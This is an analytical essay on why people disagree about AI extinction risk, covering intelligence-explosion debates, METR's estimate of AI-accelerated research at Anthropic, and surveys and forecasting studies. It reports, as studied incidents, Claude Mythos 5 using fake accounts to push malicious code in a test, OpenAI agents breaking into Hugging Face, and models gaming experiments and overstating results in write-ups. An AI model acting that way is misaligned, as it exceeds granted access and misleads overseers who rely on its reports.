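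Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. If the cause is better training, the improvement supports LeCun's expectation that engineers will correct bad behaviour when they see it. It would support Mitchell only if the models improved because they had become more capable, without any training aimed at their conduct. If the models merely recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

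### What survives the substitution test

If everyone replaced "superintelligent machine" with "machine that is better than people at achieving its goals in most situations", Russell and Mitchell would have no reason to argue over whether a machine that ruins the world to complete a simple task is superintelligent. Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation would also be much weaker, because both premises could be about the same machine. The second premise would be that such a machine could have almost any goal. Häggström gives a good reason to believe this, provided that a machine can have a stable final goal and the Tall Order is false.

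But the extinction argument also depends on a real chance that the machines people actually build will act against what people want, and predictions about this differ. Russell expects trouble for as long as engineers build machines to pursue fixed objectives. LeCun expects engineers to add safeguards and correct their mistakes before a disaster happens. Mitchell expects machines to develop a concern for people along with the abilities that would make them dangerous.

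Researchers could test Mitchell's expectation against LeCun's by comparing stronger and weaker models that had received the same training in good conduct. If Mitchell is right, the stronger models should behave better, whereas LeCun's view gives no reason to expect a difference. Mythos 5 provides some evidence against the idea that restraint comes with ability. It was capable enough to plan an attack on a real software project, and both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model they tested. However, the incident at AISI was not a controlled comparison.

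## Does greater intelligence bring greater power over the world?

A machine with a harmful goal threatens humanity only if it can achieve that goal despite people trying to stop it. On the goal-achievement conception, a more intelligent machine achieves its goals more often almost by definition. But engineers can't directly increase a machine's general ability to achieve goals. They build systems that reason faster, solve harder problems and write better code, and proponents need a reason to think that these gains together give a machine control over events. On Chollet's situated view they mostly don't, because a mind's tools, surroundings and institutions limit what it can do, and a better brain doesn't change those limits.

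Chollet used this view in a 2017 essay to argue against the intelligence explosion. He doesn't separate the question of whether a very intelligent machine could overpower people from the question of whether it could build an even more intelligent successor. Either could be true without the other. Slow progress might still lead to a machine that nobody can control, and AI might improve itself quickly but only in areas like mathematics, which give it little power over the world.

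### Chimpanzees and geniuses

Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside people's heads, in books, tools and institutions. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. He argued that civilisation already improves itself and may one day produce an AI more intelligent than a single person, but that this AI would be no more able to design its own successor than any one person is.

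In his reply on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky repeatedly uses chimpanzees as a comparison. A chimpanzee is also one part of a larger system, he argues, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. If the best human achievements show how far intelligence can go, he asks, why don't the best chimpanzee achievements show that nobody could walk on the Moon?

The comparison proves that brains matter, since no amount of schooling would enable a chimpanzee to build a rocket, but it doesn't prove that brains are enough. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do and built no rockets, so our lead over chimpanzees comes from brains and accumulated culture together. However, a machine that can read starts with much of that culture, so Chollet's point about the prehistoric child mostly doesn't apply to it.

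Chollet also argued that if the brain were the deciding factor, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed with much of the essay in a blog post that December, but he agreed that intelligence alone rarely gives a person great influence. He mentioned William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who lived most of his adult life in obscurity.

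Yudkowsky answers that people differ very little compared with how much minds could differ. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. He also could not have been born with a whole new mental ability. If an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, and evolution would have little chance to favour any of those genes. Complicated mental machinery is therefore nearly the same in everyone.

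So we can't infer the limits of machines from the limits of geniuses. This removes some of Chollet's evidence but adds none for the other side, because nobody has watched a mind 10,000 times faster than ours try to get its way. And we can still learn something from geniuses about power over *people*. Rulers have seldom been the best scientists of their day, and this kind of power seems to depend heavily on allies, position and luck.

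Machines have an advantage over human geniuses because their owners can copy them. Barak thought that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. Yudkowsky likewise doesn't care whether we think of an AI as one agent or a hundred, as long as they act coherently.

### What a game of Go can show

Yudkowsky thinks Chollet's argument depends on an unstated premise that no single system can get much further on a problem than a whole civilisation that has worked hard on it. His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go. Deep Blue had already done something similar in chess.

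Yudkowsky also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum led by four strong players. Kasparov won. Thousands of brains evidently don't add up to one brain thousands of times better, perhaps because talking connects them so slowly. Yudkowsky says that if the premise fails for chess and Go but holds for designing AI, Chollet has to explain what makes AI design special.

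AlphaGo Zero's success has a fairly good explanation. It had the complete rules, so it could simulate the game exactly. It learned for certain who had won each game, and its bad moves did no harm. One game with these features is enough to refute a premise about *all* problems, but it gives much less support to a claim about problems that lack them. Seizing power is one such problem, and so is testing a new drug, because the drug has to be tried in real bodies.

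AI design falls somewhere in between. A training experiment produces a score, but each one uses expensive computing time. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, since software can check a proof or run a test. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the much wider class of problems that people solve, and he may be right. But how easily a machine can check its own attempts is probably a better guide to how fast it will improve than how "general" the problem is.

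Yudkowsky acknowledges that his reply to Chollet doesn't make the full case for an intelligence explosion. He set out to show that Chollet's arguments fail, and Chollet's conclusion could still be true even if they do.

### Bottlenecks

Chollet compared improving a mind but not its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt. Output stays the same because the workers and machines along the belt are no faster. He expected any self-improving system to run into such bottlenecks and progress roughly linearly. His closest comparison was science. He wrote that physics arguably advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, and that mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920. As knowledge grows, each researcher needs longer training and works on a narrower subject.

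Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human institutions and brains. Every newborn has to learn everything from scratch, while a machine can copy what another machine knows. He rejects the general claim that progress is linear by pointing to world GDP, which has grown exponentially. Barak thinks science has been speeding up because it keeps producing better tools for doing science.

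An explosion depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before. In this made-up example, the first improvement takes a year and all improvements are equally large.

| Each improvement takes | Time for the tenth | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |
| The same time | 12 months | 10 years |
| 25% more time | 7.5 years | 33 years |

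In the top row, any number of improvements would fit into five years, until the machine reached some physical limit. Machines improve machines in all three rows, so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show whether improvement would become explosive. Chollet listed empires, investments and robot factories as self-improving systems that never exploded. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, and a very fast one.

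World GDP is a weaker example than he suggests. If we count each doubling of the economy as one improvement, steady growth of a few percent a year belongs in the middle row. Over the very long run, the doublings have come closer together, which supports Yudkowsky's argument, but this took centuries.

Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less about bottlenecks than their tone implies. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can experiment only on computers. He guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which means bottlenecks would cancel 95% of the gain. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which implies that the faster researchers would achieve hardly anything extra. They disagree about how much faster thinking would speed up progress, and it has become possible to look for evidence on that question.

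### Capability without power

A later skeptical argument does not assume any limit on what machines can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without resembling a separate species. They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do if somebody lets it try, from its power, which is what it actually changes. That power depends on the access, money and authority the system can obtain.

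Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI affects society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety. They don't regard such bottlenecks as permanent, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become quicker. They also observe that the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics both assume a superintelligence would remove all such obstacles.

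This is a better argument than Chollet's, because new records set by models don't refute it. It is most convincing about how soon people will benefit from AI. It is less reassuring about extinction, since rules slow down a company that wants a licence but not a machine that ignores them. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts during the UK institute's test, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both without authorisation. Those agents gained no lasting control, but they did obtain access that no institution had granted them. Organisations may also hand over authority willingly if they see competitors do so and get ahead.

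Some limits apply even to those who break the law, such as the time it takes to grow cells and build factories. Yudkowsky responds that an AI that could design proteins well enough to build its own machinery would no longer need most of the human economy. GPT-6.2's protein designs suggest that this is still some way off, since a company had to make and test them in a laboratory that people controlled.

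### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI is going to take off by improving itself, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for it. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR based the public part of that estimate on a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up.

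Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important parts of METR's assessment.

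A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would take a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, making 2. If the total rises to 4 while computing still contributes 1, algorithms must now contribute 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

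speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour), if computing power for experiments stays on its old course.

Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

The same formula gives Yudkowsky's thousandfold researchers a speed-up of about 32, not far from his guess of 50. Chollet claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck, which implies that even ten times the labour should have made little difference. If METR is right about the cause, Chollet's claim was wrong, at least for AI research.

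But METR may be wrong about the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but showed a very similar change in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of the same technique a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this explanation fairly well, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

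The difference matters because, as far as the sparse data show, each company's progress was steady both before and after its jump. A single jump to a faster but constant pace corresponds to the middle row of the table. An explosion would require each jump to lead to another. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is more cautious. He divides the loop into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first link considerably, but the case for the second only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments may still hold research back. He concludes that AI may soon automate AI research, but that the evidence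 for an explosion afterwards is far from overwhelming. Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make progress two or three times faster.

Another difficulty is that some methods pay off only in very large training runs. If improvements depend on such methods, clever machines can't make much progress without more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but expects the effect to be small because of how he thinks companies measure their progress.

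### The fall in pretraining loss

A second set of figures comes from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the company trains it further to answer questions or carry out tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of this loss on the grounds that better prediction underlies most advances in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own computer code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times as fast after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

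The break in the trend is striking, but its cause isn't clear from the figures. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The company may have solved that problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then caught up on scale. In that case, the sudden drop would look the same even if AI had contributed nothing.

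A lower loss also isn't the same as greater ability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's observation that the loss broke its trend while two capability indexes did not. So a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that models' capabilities are improving seven times as fast, and it is even weaker evidence that models are gaining power.

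### Leaving models to do the research alone

Epoch AI tested whether models could make a research discovery without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that technique.

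Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if one generously ignores how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training and still failed to match its result, so the difficulty lay partly in carrying out the idea.

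This result comes from one task, and Owen and Bye add that models are doing far better than they would have a year ago. It is also compatible with METR's result, because an assistant that cannot finish a project alone may still save a good researcher most of the working day. But an explosion requires machines to continue the work when people become the slowest part of the process, and on this evidence people were still contributing something essential. Kapoor and colleagues report similar results from their own tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks.

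### A proof in 88 hours

Mathematics is the clearest example of machines pulling ahead where results are easy to check. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

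Chollet's remark that mathematics moves no faster than in 1920 looks less convincing now. He also said that if brains were the deciding factor, exceptional ones would solve problems that people thought unsolvable. A large group of AI agents has since done something close to that. Whoever deserves the credit for the method, the agents also built on generations of human mathematics, as he would expect.

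The proof is very limited evidence about power, however. People chose the problem, paid for the computers and could have switched them off. No one was trying to stop the agents, and they didn't need to persuade anybody, obtain materials or wait for an experiment. Software can check whether a proof is correct. Taking control of a country is different in each of these respects, and an opponent who notices the attempt can change the situation halfway through. The agents did show that thousands of copies can work together on one very hard problem for several days. Machines would need that ability, among many others, to overpower people.

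### The dispute without the word

Yudkowsky came close to applying the substitution test himself. In the MIRI reply, he pointed out that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that a similar gap between machines and people would be worth worrying about whatever it was called.

Part of the disagreement is only about how to define intelligence. Chollet treats books, laboratories and the internet as surroundings that make a mind more or less intelligent, while Yudkowsky treats the skill to use them as part of the mind's own intelligence. An AI with access to a laboratory can do the same things under either definition. Narayanan and Kapoor can also doubt that a machine will run the world without denying that it is superintelligent.

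Disagreements about causes and forecasts are left over. One can state them as questions without using "intelligence" at all:

- If AI does ten times as much research work but computing power grows no faster than before, how much faster do models improve?
- Does each improvement make the next one come sooner?
- How much access and authority could a machine obtain from people who didn't want it to have them?

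In 2017, Chollet would have answered these three questions "hardly any faster", "no" and probably "not much". Yudkowsky expects a large effect in all three cases. METR's figures are relevant to the research questions, and would be more useful if Anthropic released the evidence it redacted. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the measurements that would show whether improvements can keep accelerating without more hardware. No comparable measurements exist for the question about access and authority, and benchmark scores and proofs cannot replace them.

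## How much of the disagreement is about words?

The substitution test applies to one exchange at a time, and a few famous exchanges may not be typical. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared thousands of pairs of arguments about extinction from AI and found that only about 4% of the basic disagreements were over definitions. That figure probably leaves out many cases in which people used a word such as "intelligence" in different senses without arguing about its definition.

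### Sorting the arguments of podcast guests

Koçak and colleagues used nearly 500 long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, dating from April 2018 to March 2026. The guests include LeCun, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell and Hassabis. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. DeepSeek and Claude did each step separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

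On extinction, the guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person, gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as pairs of conclusions that one person could not hold together. They then searched for the premises on which the two arguments conflicted, and counted a conflict as a root disagreement if settling another conflict would not resolve it.

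LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, disagreed on seven points, none of them about what intelligence is. Three of these disagreements don't depend on the others. LeCun expects gradual progress, while Yampolskiy expects machines that keep modifying themselves. LeCun also thinks that good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy replies that extinction allows no second chance. The other four disagreements, such as whether anyone can guarantee that a machine will obey, depend on whether progress is gradual.

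The table gives the results for extinction and for two other topics that the researchers analysed in the same way.

| Type of claim | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Human relationships: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
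| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Guests who talked about extinction relied on current facts more than on anything else, but the two sides disagreed about facts only half as often as that would suggest. They disagreed much more than expected about forecasts and causes. For definitions, the difference between the two columns is small enough to be chance. The models could evidently recognise an open dispute over a definition, because definitions account for about a tenth of the root disagreements about relationships, where guests argued over whether a bond with an AI companion counts as a genuine human connection.

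### What the 4% leaves out

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check how the models classified the conflicts. When DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict about extinction, they classified it the same way 84.6% of the time. Classification errors at that rate make little difference to a figure of 40%, but could easily halve or double a figure of 4%. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, all from guests on one podcast.

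Most of these guests never debated each other, so they had no chance to ask each other what a word meant. Across all topics, the guests left 39.7% of their definitions unstated, and the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. The summaries covered only AI's risks and effects, so if a guest spent an hour on the nature of intelligence and ten minutes on extinction, most of that hour was left out of the summaries used for the analysis.

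A more basic problem is that verbal disputes seldom look like disputes over definitions. The argument about the man and the squirrel appears to involve two incompatible claims about the same event, so the models would probably have classified it as a disagreement about a current fact. The 4% is therefore closer to the share of disputes that are openly about a definition than to the share that would disappear if everyone used words the same way.

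Several of the causal arguments the researchers catalogued depend on what intelligence is. Four guests argued that genuine intelligence involves weighing many goals against each other, so a truly superintelligent machine would not pursue one goal to the point of catastrophe. This is close to Mitchell's view. Three guests argued that a system can be highly intelligent without being autonomous. Another argument matches Chollet's 2017 case against an intelligence explosion, which is based on the idea that intelligence is situated.

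The classification is also inconsistent. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that the extinction argument contradicts itself, because it involves a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet limited enough to follow a rule blindly. This is a contradiction only if cleverness includes the sense to question a rule. The models classed his conflict with Yudkowsky over this as causal, but the researchers classed a similar conflict between two other guests, about whether the superintelligence scenario makes sense, as definitional.

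The catalogue allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. It lists 101 supporting arguments on the optimistic side, some perhaps more than once. By a generous count, nine of them rest on a view of what intelligence is. Moving all nine into the definitional category would noticeably raise its share but not make it the main source of disagreement. The count misses speakers who use "intelligent" in an unusual sense without saying so. Koçak and colleagues mention "underlying conceptualizations of intelligence and control" among the sources of disagreement, but have no category for them.

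### Opponents who understood each other

A better way to detect a verbal dispute is to give opponents time to find out what the other side means. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and two experts. The 11 proponents were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median proponent 31.

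During the discussions, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the proponents' fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six proponents who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

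Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. If they had only been using "intelligence" in different senses, eight weeks of discussion should have exposed the confusion and brought their estimates closer together. The organisers also kept the word out of the forecast, defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

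Another question came even closer to the substitution test. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median proponent answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. They disagreed by four centuries about when AI would have this power, and they didn't need to agree on what intelligence is to answer. However, the question is not perfectly clear. One reader wondered whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people took the advice of AI systems that faithfully served their interests.

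The organisers also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. In one example, a proponent starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%.

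One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluators now called METR would find by 2030 that AI systems could operate dangerously on their own, which included avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. So events before 2030, or at least those participants thought of, explain little of the disagreement. A reader noticed that this question was ambiguous too. A system might avoid deactivation by renting computers from several companies and copying itself onto them, or by breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

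According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the main differences were over four questions:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

These are forecasts and causal questions, which fits what Koçak and colleagues found using a different method. The organisers saw more general differences in outlook behind them. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Proponents gave such arguments more weight, and they started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents.

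That comparison brings intelligence back into the argument, because it puts mammoths, people and machines on one scale. A proponent can make the comparison without using the word "intelligence", by saying that a species with better weapons, planning and cooperation wiped out species without them. A skeptic can then ask whether machines will have comparable advantages over people, which is a clearer question than whether they will be more intelligent.

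The choice of outcome made more difference than anything the participants said about intelligence. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population and very low human well-being as well as extinction, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome and the median proponent 40%. The period and the list of outcomes changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But people who are 20 percentage points apart on one question may be only 10 apart on another, and "AI risk" could refer to either question.

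### A survey with one definition of AGI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in or study AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly those who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers. Field gave everyone the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

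The table shows how many agreed with each statement, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
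| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Even with a shared definition of AGI, people disagreed about when and how it could be built. The last two rows also show how much people's answers depend on the wording of a question. At least a fifth of the participants must have agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% but often hears others put it at 50% could consistently agree with both statements.

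The answers formed two clusters. People who thought others overstate the risks also tended to expect AI to be a tool without goals that people can reliably turn off. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool" and the contrasting one "AI as an uncontrollable agent", and concludes that some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is. This is partly right, but people also disagree about whether future systems will resist being turned off, which is a prediction researchers can test as systems appear. Each label also combines two separate questions, whether AI has goals and whether people can control it. LeCun wants to build machines that pursue objectives, which makes them agents, but he still expects people to control them.

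Many participants did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from rejecting its premises. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample know the terms because of their jobs.

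Other results in the survey count against the explanation too. Half the participants expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the technical name for an argument that it would. Participants' opinions also hardly changed after they read a short passage, which for most of them was a warning about the dangers of technology. Teaching skeptics the proponents' vocabulary therefore seems unlikely to persuade many of them.

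### The 2023 Munk debate

In June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell publicly debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Steven Byrnes, who agrees with the motion, later described five ways the two sides had talked past each other, none of which concerns the meaning of "intelligence".

One of the five, though, is about the word "threat". LeCun suggested that AI poses no existential threat because people will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to the danger of fire spreading through a city. One person may say there is little danger because the fire service prevents it, and another may say the danger is why the city needs a fire service. They could agree on every fact about fires and still disagree about whether fire is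 a threat, depending on whether "threat" means the danger with precautions or without them. Byrnes thought this caused only a little of the confusion.

The debaters also kept changing the subject. They argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models could become dangerous, though the motion mentioned neither dates nor language models. Byrnes points out that people would call a giant meteor an existential threat even if it were due to hit the Earth in 2123. The debaters also moved from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias, which is a claim about priorities. Both sides also presented their arguments in ways meant to win the audience's goodwill, apart from the reasons they gave.

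Flint, by contrast, traced much of Mitchell's 2021 debate with Russell to the word "intelligent". The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern different debates. LeCun, who took part only in the later one, shares the proponents' view that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. Byrnes may also have overlooked an ambiguity that favours his own side, because he uses "intelligence" as proponents do. One of his four points about what might change Mitchell's mind is the ambiguity of "common sense", which is part of what she means by general intelligence.

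In response to Mitchell, Byrnes also argues that nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, and that 30 years is still within the foreseeable future. He thinks a danger can be worth taking seriously before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, he argues, we would have no such model, yet nobody would dismiss the possibility of the aliens wiping us out. He expects his main disagreement with LeCun to be technical. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build an obedient human-level AI, while Byrnes believes LeCun's design would produce machines with a callous disregard for people.

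Disagreement about evidence recurs throughout this material. Andreessen dismissed the extinction argument as untestable, and the superforecasters distrusted long chains of theory. Two people may agree completely on what "superintelligent" means and still disagree about whether an argument about something nobody has built can justify a 20% probability.

### Realists and pluralists about intelligence

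Oldenburg and colleagues think ideas about intelligence matter much more than these results suggest. They argue that researchers lean towards one of two conceptions, usually without stating it, and so read the same evidence in opposite ways. They compare this to Thomas Kuhn's theory that a scientist's theoretical framework affects what counts as significant evidence.

Intelligence realists hold that a single universal process makes a system intelligent, and that scientists can discover this process and rank systems by how closely each one approximates it. Legg and Hutter's measure is a clear example of this view. Pluralists see intelligence as many different abilities, each belonging to a particular kind of agent in particular surroundings, with no common scale. A pluralist would see no point in asking whether a migrating bird's sense of direction is more or less intelligent than the social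 skills of an elephant herd.

As models have grown larger and trained on more data, they have tended to improve smoothly and predictably on a wide variety of tasks. Realists take this as a sign that the models are approaching the universal process, while pluralists see it as improvement on the tasks that researchers chose to test. When a model fails, realists tend to see an engineering problem that more data may solve, while pluralists tend to see a basic mismatch between the model and the task. Realists worry most about superintelligence and look for one general way to align it, whereas pluralists expect different dangers in different areas and want a separate remedy for each.

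If this is right, many of the forecasts and causal claims that make up two-thirds of the podcast's root disagreements about extinction could follow from unstated ideas about intelligence. Someone who believes intelligence is one universal process will naturally expect a machine that improves at mathematics to improve at persuasion. The analysis of the podcast would record this expectation only as a forecast.

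But the scheme has a weakness as an explanation. Oldenburg and colleagues identify a researcher's conception from eight indicators, including how the researcher interprets the progress of larger models and which AI risks they emphasise. If a focus on superintelligence is used to classify someone as a realist, their realism can't then explain that focus. To show that the conception comes first, Oldenburg and colleagues would need to identify it independently, for example by asking people about animals before asking them about AI.

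Chollet is a good test case because Oldenburg and colleagues class his ARC benchmark as realist. They present it as part of an effort to create a universal test that could compare very different systems. The table compares his views with five of their indicators.

| Indicator | Realist | Pluralist | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal capacity | Many abilities with no common measure | Efficient learning, always over some chosen range of tasks |
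| Benchmarks | A combined score across domains | A separate score for each domain | A single score for each ARC test |
| Comparisons | Ranks all kinds of system | Refuses to compare different kinds | Compares machines with people, on tasks people can learn |
| Gains from larger models | Progress towards AGI | Optimisation for particular benchmarks | In 2025, no real gain in generalisation from larger-scale pretraining |
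| AI risk | Superintelligence | Particular, near-term harms | In 2017, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible |

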